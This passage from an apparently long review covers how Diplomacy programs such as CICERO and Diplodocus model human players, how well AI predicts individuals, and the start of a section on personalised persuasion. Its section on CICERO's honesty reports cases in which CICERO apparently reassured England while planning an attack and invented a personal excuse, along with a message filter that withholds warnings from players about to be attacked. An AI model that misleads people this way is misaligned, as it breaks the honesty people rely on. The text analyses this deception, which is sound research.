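| Highest-ranked person (13 games) | 25% ± 6 | 2 | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, with Diplodocus-High leading it by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not conclusively separate Diplodocus from BRBot or show that Diplodocus outperforms the best people. They conclude that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which affected the data.

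The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is clearer in the games among programs, where Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. But five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL, so many of the opponents behaved as Diplodocus's planning assumes. The 10-point gap may therefore overstate its advantage over BRBot in games with people.

Three expert players also reviewed games by the four programs without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" while another called it "very weak". Their agreement about the overall order is therefore stronger evidence than their individual grades.

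All the accounts were anonymous, so no program could have used a model of an individual player. Diplodocus relies mainly on a population model. Its networks take recent orders as input, which gives it some information about the current game, but the range of λ it assumes for a player does not change as that player reveals their style. One expert noticed that when a neighbour declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same one. Inferring more about each player during the game might have helped it change plans, but it ranked first in the tournament without doing so.

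### Why responding only to imitated people falls short

BRBot plays the best response to its model of people, so any failure must come from the model. Imitation networks make serious mistakes more often than the people they learned from. A program that counts on those mistakes will take risks that fail when people don't make them.

An invented example shows the difference. The imitation network gives a 30% chance that a neighbour will leave a supply centre unguarded. An attack gains 0.3 if the centre is unguarded and costs 0.1 if it is not, so against the imitation network it is worth

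$$0.30 \times 0.3 - 0.70 \times 0.1 = 0.02.$$

BRBot would attack. But if guarding the centre is worth 0.1 more to the neighbour than leaving it, piKL with λ = 0.1 lowers the predicted chance that the centre is unguarded to 13.6%. The attack is then worth −0.046, so the program stays at home.

A best response can also overfit, learning to exploit errors that the network makes but people don't. Such an advantage can be narrow. Jacob and colleagues report that an earlier best-response program, built by Gray and colleagues, averaged 69% against six copies of the imitation program it was designed to beat, but only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, which plans ahead.

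Repeated blunders also distort the estimated value of a position. In Diplomacy, players can form a stalemate line, a defence that nobody can break as long as the defenders give the right orders. If a program models the defenders with the imitation network, which sooner or later gives a wrong order, it will value the position as if an attacker could break a line that good players would hold. Diplodocus practises against players that make fewer blunders, so it learns more accurate values for such positions.

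The experts' comments on BRBot suggest a related problem with cooperation. One described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", sending friendly signals to every other power at once, so none of them could learn anything from the signals. Another said that its support orders often made no sense. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test the cause, but playing with six imitators that never weigh an offer against their own interests would be poor practice for forming an alliance.

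### Human-regularised training since 2025

Penalties for departing from human play predate piKL. DeepMind's StarCraft 2 program AlphaStar used one in 2019, mainly to help it explore and keep a variety of strategies. More recent projects use such penalties, as piKL does, to make programs easier for people to work with.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compares programs for Hanabi, a cooperative game, trained with different weights on the penalty. Two of them scored well above an imitation program when playing with copies of themselves, but did badly when paired with the imitation program. The program with the strongest penalty, at λ = 0.70, avoided this problem, but it scored less with copies of itself than the program with no penalty did. The unpenalised program did worse the more closely its partner stuck to human play. All the partners were programs, so the results don't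 establish how well each program would do with people. The values of λ also can't be compared with those in Diplomacy, because their effect depends on the size of the rewards.

The driving programs of Cornelisse and colleagues use the penalty only during training, with no piKL search when the car is on the road. They measure the penalty in situations that the program reaches through its own driving, which may differ from anything in the recorded human data. They also reverse the order of the two strategies in the KL divergence:

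$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

piKL's version makes it expensive to do things that people rarely do. The reversed version makes it expensive to rule out things that people often do. In the two-action example, a program that always chooses the action people take 10% of the time pays a penalty of 2.30 under piKL's version. Under the reversed version the penalty is infinite, because the program never takes the action that people choose 90% of the time. Jacob and colleagues, whose own experiments used both directions, did not find the exact form critical.

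## What did CICERO know about the people it played, and what won its games?

Unlike Diplodocus, CICERO played Diplomacy with messages, and it used piKL to plan around what people wrote as well as how they usually move.

### From a message to a set of orders

In an example from the CICERO paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO is playing France and fighting England, although both would gain from a truce. CICERO has just suggested one so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and its next move depends on England's reply.

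| England's reply | CICERO's response |
|---|---|
| Offers to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | Predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it expects CICERO to betray it | Predicts a 90% chance of an English attack, attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
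| Offers to leave the Channel if CICERO moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they are |

CICERO begins with an action model, a network trained on human games from webDiplomacy. The researchers had 125,261 games, and 40,408 of them included messages, with almost 13 million messages in total. The network takes in the board, recent orders and CICERO's conversations, and predicts the orders that people would give. CICERO keeps 35 plausible sets of orders for each player, and piKL uses the predicted probabilities of these sets as its anchor policy.

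The action model is too easily fooled to be used on its own. In one test, it gave a 94% chance that England would carry an army across the sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model changed its prediction to an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that people in the recorded games usually sent such thanks after a real agreement, so the network learned to treat thanks as a sign that the move would happen.

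piKL corrects for this by also considering what each player would gain. CICERO runs it separately for each of the other six players, because conversations are private and Austria, for example, can't react to a deal it doesn't know about. CICERO then combines the six predictions and chooses the orders that do best against them, with a small bonus for orders that fit its conversations. In the third row of the table, CICERO rejects England's terms because leaving Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable.

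The plan then controls what CICERO writes. Each message starts from an intent, which consists of the orders CICERO plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give. To choose the recipient's orders, CICERO rules out any that the recipient is unlikely to give or that people would be unlikely to discuss at that point, then picks whichever of the rest helps CICERO most.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. To train it, the researchers labelled each message in the human games with the orders it implied, assuming the sender was honest. If a player promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally still contain the support. The network that produced these labels learned from games with the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive removed. The researchers identified those turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to bring a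 complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". With these labels, the model could learn to write messages that matched its plan, even though it was trained on messages from players who often lied.

Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a model given only the conversation. They rated 37% of CICERO's messages as high quality, compared with 21% of the other model's.

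Finally, CICERO filters the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. Another filter removes messages that would make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates how the recipient would act after reading each of eight candidates. If the difference between them matters enough, this filter drops the three that would leave CICERO worst off, which helps stop CICERO from warning players that it is about to attack them.

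CICERO recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it gives the orders in its latest plan.

### Which of the four levels did CICERO have?

CICERO had a population model, because its action and language models were trained on the games of thousands of strangers. Like Diplodocus, it used a fixed anchor policy in self-play training, so its estimates of who was winning were also based on roughly human play for the rest of the game.

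It also made inferences during the game, as the three replies from England show. But its networks could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, including the board and past orders, so earlier conversations could drop out in a long game. CICERO also assumed the same range of λ values, from 0.001 to 0.3, for every player. If a player kept breaking deals for small gains, the action model's predictions could change, but CICERO never updated its estimate of how strongly that player pursued reward. It had no separate lie detector during play, so it judged a promise by how people usually act after making one and by whether the sender would gain from breaking it.

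CICERO's models received player ratings, but CICERO did not use them to assess its opponents. The language model received a rating from 1 to 5 for the writer of each message. During games the researchers set it to 5, roughly the top 20% of players, so that CICERO would write like a strong player. The action model also received a rating, but Bakhtin and colleagues do not report its setting during play.

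CICERO had no models of individual people. Its listed inputs contain nothing from earlier games, and players in the league could not see each other's usernames. Two people played 11 games with CICERO, and it started from the same general model each time. The researchers blocked the phrase "previous game" in its messages because the language model tended to produce references to earlier games that had never happened.

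### Forty games in an online league

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022, in a league that allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. Its score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is a fairer comparison because every point CICERO gained also lowered the others' average.

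Bakhtin and colleagues ranked CICERO among players with more than one game, because many people played only once and one lucky game could put them near the top. CICERO was in the top 10% of this group, and it was fourth out of 46 in their table of scores. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

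The website told users it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell players which games included a program. In earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games indicated that anyone thought they were playing with an AI, although one person voiced a suspicion afterwards. The researchers think the short turns helped hide the program, because people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

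Every league game used the complete system. Nobody repeated the league with a version of CICERO that sent no messages or had no model of people, so the score doesn't show which part of the system produced it.

The league games give some indirect evidence about the value of negotiating. Bakhtin and colleagues compared CICERO's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. They did the same for Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages. The figures are averages per game.

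| Orders | Supports between players that changed the result | Supported moves that the other player actually made |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| CICERO after negotiating | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| CICERO before negotiating | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Negotiation increased the number of supported moves that matched by about a quarter, but CICERO still coordinated less than people did, so something else must explain the gap in final scores between CICERO and its human opponents. How many points the extra coordination was worth is unknown, because the researchers did not continue the games from the alternative orders.

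### Removing parts of CICERO

The researchers tested altered versions of CICERO only in simulated games among programs. In each game, one program played against six copies of another. The opponents were either copies of CICERO or imitation programs, which copied human orders and messages without planning. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

| Version of CICERO | Score against six imitation programs | Score against six CICEROs |
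|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores the others' | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Messages not based on a plan, and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Position values learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Sending messages seemed decisive against imitation programs, though what the messages said hardly mattered. Removing the plans and filters didn't lower the score and may have raised it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The imitation programs learned this pattern, so anyone who wrote to them a lot could win their cooperation. People are unlikely to be won over so easily.

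Sending more messages made little difference in games among copies of CICERO, which check whether a move benefits them. A version that neither sent nor read messages scored about 4 points less than the standard one, so conversation had some value. Replacing the values learned in self-play lowered the score by about 6 points against both kinds of opponent, which supports the view that CICERO owed much of its strength to judging positions well.

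### Playing people who knew about the program

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, designed a study to separate CICERO's tactics from its communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the other seats. The people came from online Diplomacy forums and knew that a computer was playing. Each turn lasted ten minutes.

Before negotiating, human players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies. For CICERO's plans, the researchers used the intents it had recorded. They trained a parser to extract the moves mentioned in messages, so they could compare what each player planned, said and ordered.

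An attempt at persuasion succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. A player broke a commitment if they said they would make a move and did not.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but this overstates its advantage over people because it occupied 99 of the 168 seats. If every player had been equally strong, its copies would have won about 14 games between them. CICERO also held more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The difference was largest for Austria, where CICERO held 7.9 centres to people's 1.0, and smallest for Italy, where it held 4.1 to their 3.9.

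People were also usually outnumbered by copies of one program, and even good players can do badly in that position. SearchBot, for example, scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. The effect is probably smaller with CICERO, which stays closer to human play than DORA does, but the league is a fairer test of CICERO's strength because it put one CICERO among six people.

The measures of communication point the other way.

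| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as CICERO did with them. CICERO sent people 6,960 messages over the 24 games, so at these rates it changed a person's planned move roughly 60 times, or two or three times per game across all its copies. These changes seem too few to account for its lead in supply centres, though one changed move can sometimes decide a game.

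Some of the gap may come from suspicion, because players knew a program was present and became good at spotting it. By the end of a game, their guesses had an F-score of 0.81, where 1 means they found every copy and accused no human. They also lied to CICERO more often, marking 273 of their own messages to it as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%). In the league, where nobody had been warned, CICERO might have been more persuasive. The measure also leaves out persuasion that doesn't involve a specific move, such as talking someone into an alliance.

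Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which CICERO played only itself. Three copies in each game could communicate and four could not. They sent ordinary English, messages restricted to game moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results suggest that CICERO gains little from talking to itself, but they can't establish how much it gains from talking to people.

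These results suggest that CICERO won mainly by choosing better orders, with some help from coordination and little from changing people's minds. But choosing better orders in Diplomacy requires a model of people. Wongkamjan and colleagues separate tactics from communication, and CICERO's predictions of human moves are part of tactics. In the tournament without messages, Diplodocus, which planned around such predictions, scored about twice as much as DORA, which did not. CICERO therefore probably needed its population model to win.

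CICERO also used conversation to gather information. If England's reply shows that England will attack, CICERO can defend itself without persuading England of anything. None of the experiments with people measured how much CICERO gained from reading messages as opposed to sending them.

### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled CICERO's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Meta, which built CICERO, likewise describes the plans behind the messages as often good for both sides. The main support for calling CICERO honest is that it bases each message on the orders it intends to give at that moment. The researchers chose this design knowing it could reveal an attack to the victim.

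Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, dispute the description with examples from CICERO's games. In one, CICERO, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it reassured England after making the plan with Germany. In another example, a technical fault stopped CICERO from playing for ten minutes, and it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

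The second example is easier to explain. Intents cover only moves, so the planner has no control over what CICERO writes about anything else, and the language model imitates what people write. The researchers knew CICERO invented details of a personal life and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

CICERO's design also allows it to break its promises about moves. It can promise support in good faith, receive a message from someone else, and change its plan before the turn ends. Its only incentive to keep the promise is a small bonus, with a weight of 0.003, for orders that fit its conversations. Suppose its conversations make one set of orders ten times as likely as another. The bonus then favors the likelier orders by $0.003 \times \log 10$, or about 0.007, so CICERO will choose the less expected orders if they raise its predicted final score by more than 0.7 percentage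 points. The planner also ignores the effect of a broken promise on later negotiations, because CICERO considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves.

CICERO's promises about future turns are even weaker. When it writes a message, it plans only the current turn's orders, and a model that imitates people fills in the later ones. A statement about what it will do next year therefore may not match anything its planner has evaluated.

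The North Sea exchange could also have come from the way CICERO handled several conversations at once. To speed up replies, the researchers ran each conversation on a separate computer. A new message from Germany did not interrupt a message to England that was already under way, so the message to England could be slightly out of date. The filter for contradictions also missed some messages. It caught 65% in a test with only 20 messages that contradicted CICERO's intent. Any of these weaknesses might explain what CICERO told England, but nobody has published an analysis of which one did.

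Much of the dispute depends on what counts as deception. CICERO's planner has no step that selects a false statement to mislead someone, which supports Meta's description. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so they need not show that CICERO intended to deceive. The filter that drops messages that would hurt CICERO's position comes closest to their definition, because it selects messages by their predicted effect on the recipient. It mostly withholds information, but a player who is about to be attacked may still be left with a false belief.

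The data from Wongkamjan and colleagues do not settle the question. CICERO broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to each other. But only about half of the cases flagged by the researchers' method were real broken commitments. The method also missed broken alliances and promises spread over a long conversation, so it might have missed the North Sea case. Players thought 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. But they were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five among 2,276 messages between people. Their suspicion is therefore weak evidence that CICERO lied more, though it may help explain why CICERO persuaded them less.

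### Language models that play Diplomacy

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general-purpose language model to the version of the game without messages. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, which reduces a choice among as many as $10^{64}$ combinations to a series of choices among about 26 actions. To create training data, the researchers had DipNet play games and used piKL to evaluate possible orders. DipNet, which imitates people, was also the anchor policy, so DipLLM gained some knowledge of how people play.

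In a pool of five programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and CICERO 20.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% of the training data that CICERO used, though they inferred CICERO's total from the computing hardware. In the main comparison, CICERO played without its usual in-game planning. When the researchers restored that planning, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of its games against six CICEROs.

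General language models can also play Diplomacy with messages, without special training. Early in 2025, most of the models tested in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) could not finish a minimal single-player version of the game. Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game. In its standard test, the model being tested plays France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the benchmark's scale (p = 0.021). With negotiation, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Skill at choosing moves may matter less once players can make deals, although 20 games per model is a small sample.

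The opponents in these tests were programs. The talkative version of CICERO also played against imitation programs, and it scored 50% by flooding them with messages. Success against other language models may depend on similar weaknesses, so the results can't show how well a current model would negotiate with people.

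## How well can AI systems predict a particular person?

CICERO predicted strangers' moves from thousands of other people's games and kept no records on individual opponents. Data about a particular person helps only if it improves on a good prediction of what people in general do. The usual way of reporting accuracy makes that improvement hard to see.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

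Suppose five people each receive an offer in the ultimatum game with 10 coins. The smallest offers they would accept are 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. A population model predicts 3 for everyone. This matches the group's average, and the errors of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 2 average 0.8, or 8% of the scale from 0 to 10. A common measure of accuracy subtracts that percentage from 100%, which gives 92%. Yet the model doesn't distinguish the person who would accept 1 coin from the person who insists on half.

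A proposer who offers everyone 3 coins keeps 7 from each of four people and gets nothing from the fifth. The total is 28, the most any uniform offer can earn. A proposer who knew the least each person would accept would earn 9 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 5 = 35, a quarter more.

Correlation across people is a better test of individual prediction, because it measures whether people predicted to have higher limits actually have them. A model that predicted 3, 5, 5, 5 and 7 would have a perfect correlation, although its accuracy would be only 80%. A model that predicts 3 for everyone cannot rank people.

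### Predicting people in general

Centaur is one of the broadest population models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They used 90% of the participants for training and the other 10% for testing.

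The researchers scored each model by the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the participant actually did, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and a collection of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, a subject they had kept out of its training data.

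Like piKL's anchor policy, Centaur was trained on data from people other than those whose choices it predicted. But it predicted each choice after reading the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, so its score reflects what it inferred about that participant as well as what it had learned about people in general.

Most of the criticism of Centaur concerns what it explains. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim on publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a model that reproduces people's choices must share their mental processes. Someone who only wants to beat an opponent can ignore this objection as long as the predictions are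 accurate. It matters more in unfamiliar situations, where a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons may fail.

Ordinary AI assistants predict people less well than the raw models they come from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using data from about 208,000 participants. Training a raw model to be an assistant made its predictions of human choices worse in almost every comparison. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Centaur's training had the opposite effect, improving predictions on tasks it had not seen by 0.28 on average (standard error 0.10), so developers could train a model to predict people better.

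Many of the assistants' errors come from overestimating how rational people are. Offered $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10, a person who maximises average winnings takes the gamble, which is worth $6 on average, but people often prefer the certain money. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked that year's models to predict human choices in 9,831 problems of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises average winnings, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what the humans had chosen.

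People make a similar mistake about each other. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. A model can therefore seem to understand people well but predict their behavior badly.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins, a player can lose by overestimating how far the others reason. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. If everyone sees this, nobody guesses higher than 66.7, and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument leads down to 0, the equilibrium. But if people average 30, the target is 20, and a player who guesses 0 will probably lose to someone who followed the argument for fewer steps.

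In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions of opponents, taken from earlier experiments with people, to five models from 2024. Each model answered 50 times per description. The table shows the average guesses for three versions of the game with 18 players. The winning number is two-thirds of the average that people chose in the original experiment.

| Opponents described to the model | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
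|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

GPT-4o and Claude guessed slightly too high against the economics students and clearly too low against the conference audience, whose sophistication they overestimated. Gemini guessed too low every time, and Llama too high. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* summarises the result as models playing "too smart" and losing, which describes only some of the guesses. Guessing below people's average is not a mistake in itself, because the winning number also lies below it.

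All the models except Llama guessed much lower when told that their opponents were experts. Claude's guesses averaged 6.7 against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking and 41.9 against people with low scores. Part of this adjustment may be role-play, though, because the prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group and had the same skills as its opponents. In one answer, Claude wrote as someone with a low test score who goes with their first instinct. The study also used averages from earlier experiments, so no person played against these models.

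With only two players, the lower guess always wins, since two-thirds of the average is closer to the smaller number. A guess of 0 therefore cannot lose, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent. Each of the five models still guessed above 10 on average. People often miss this too. In the original experiment, 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which people played against language models. Participants guessed lower against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people. They overestimated the models, which were the old versions GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Both models guessed 50, so any guess below 50 would have beaten them in this three-player game.

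Newer models have improved at this kind of reasoning, at least when someone describes the opponent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models on four games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, a player asks for a sum between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70, one who expects the opponent to ask for 70 asks for 68, and one who expects 68 asks for 66.

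When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model came within one step of the right move more than 80% of the time in every game. The researchers then replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past moves. With the least random histories, the models chose the right move 81% to 91% of the time in the game above, but only 55% to 66% in a five-player version, 10% to 18% in an auction and less than 3% in a bargaining game. Most errors in the auction were a single step, but in the bargaining game the models were usually far off. These results suggest that current models can use a description of an opponent much more reliably than they can infer one from past moves. The opponents were simulated, so results with people could differ.

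### Chess players with a record

Chess is a good game for testing models of individual players because online players leave thousands of recorded games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Maia, the population model to which Jacob and colleagues added a search, matched just over 52% of human moves at best. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young and colleagues then adjusted Maia to single players. The adjusted models gave higher probabilities to the moves those players made, including the major blunders an opponent would most like to foresee.

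*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that this method needed about 5,000 games per player before it improved on Maia. The paper presents Maia4All, a method that needs less data from each new player. It first learns from a pool of players with about 2,500 games each, then bases its initial model of a new player on the most similar players in the pool. With 20 games from the new player, it predicted moves about 1.9 percentage points better than the population model. The best gain reported with larger amounts of data was just over 2.5 points.

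In a 40-move game, a gain of 1.9 points is less than one extra move predicted correctly. Better population models have raised accuracy by more. *Amadeus* (2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, about five points above the original Maia, though the two figures may come from different test games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that counting matched moves ignores the natural variation in one person's play, so this measure may understate what a model of an individual has learned.

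### A thousand interviewed people

A chess record shows a person's past choices in the same game, but outside games an AI would more often have what people have said about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, test and games, which showed how consistent each person was.

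In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's interview and survey answers and predicts the answers the researchers held back. The table compares these simulations with predictions that use no information about the person and with simulations that use only demographic details such as age, race and politics.

| What the model predicts | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Person's own answers two weeks later |
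|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (share correct) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (average error, scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games (average error, scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

For survey answers, personal data closed two-thirds of the gap between predicting the most common answer for everyone and predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeat them. For personality, it closed about half. Demographic details, which many companies already hold, added almost nothing in either case.

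Simulations given a random fifth of the interview transcript and no survey answers kept about three-quarters of the full transcript's advantage over demographics. They got 67.1% of the survey answers right, compared with 69.4% for the whole transcript. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from looking up opinions that people stated in the interview.

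The economic games are the closest of these tasks to bargaining, and there the personal data didn't help. People's choices were stable enough over two weeks that more accurate predictions were possible, but the simulations leaned towards the choice that earns the most money, as GPT-4o did with gambles. Adding the interview and surveys did not reduce this bias. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

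### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Researchers and companies call such simulations digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built them for more than 2,000 people from each person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate on held-back questions, or 87.7% after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers. Even a method that ignores individual differences can score high on the second measure. In Park and colleagues' data, giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5).

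Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share a particular article, and compared each person's response with their twin's. Accuracy is measured as in the coin example, and correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

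| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full file improved accuracy by 1.4 points over a model given no information about the person, and its advantage over demographics alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). It helped to tell people apart, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

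Park and colleagues found a much larger gain, and several differences between the studies could explain it. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and many of their survey questions concern opinions like those in the files, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks, which compares a simulation's answers with a generic answer and with the actual person's. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic answer 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and surveys agreed with the generic answer 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. This suggests that a detailed file can make a simulation resemble one person more than people in general, at least on the kinds of question the file covers.

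A small amount of information about a person rarely lets a model predict that person well. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt, where available, and predictions of individual choices barely changed (between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from text they had written. Most models' estimates stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

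A model of a particular person helps most when an AI needs to predict that person's opinions or personality and has their own account of related subjects. It adds a few points at most in predicting chess moves, and so far nothing in predicting how people divide money or whether they cooperate. Park and colleagues did reduce the error in the economic games, from 0.28 to 0.24, by training an open-weight model on other participants' choices, interviews and surveys. The same model trained with only demographic details had an error of 0.25. Both versions made the same prediction for nearly everyone, so the improvement came from a better model of people in general.

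## Does an AI persuade people better when it knows who they are?

An AI that predicts someone's choices poorly might still persuade them better if it knows something about them. Many warnings about AI and politics involve personalisation, which means adapting a message to information about the person receiving it. In experiments so far, personalisation has made AI only slightly more persuasive. In the largest experiment, the average conversation moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, and giving the AI personal data in advance added less than half a point.

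An AI with no prior data about someone can also adapt to them using what it infers during the conversation. Experiments that test the effect of giving an AI personal data don't measure this, because the AI in the comparison group can also respond to whatever the person writes.

### Debates with GPT-4

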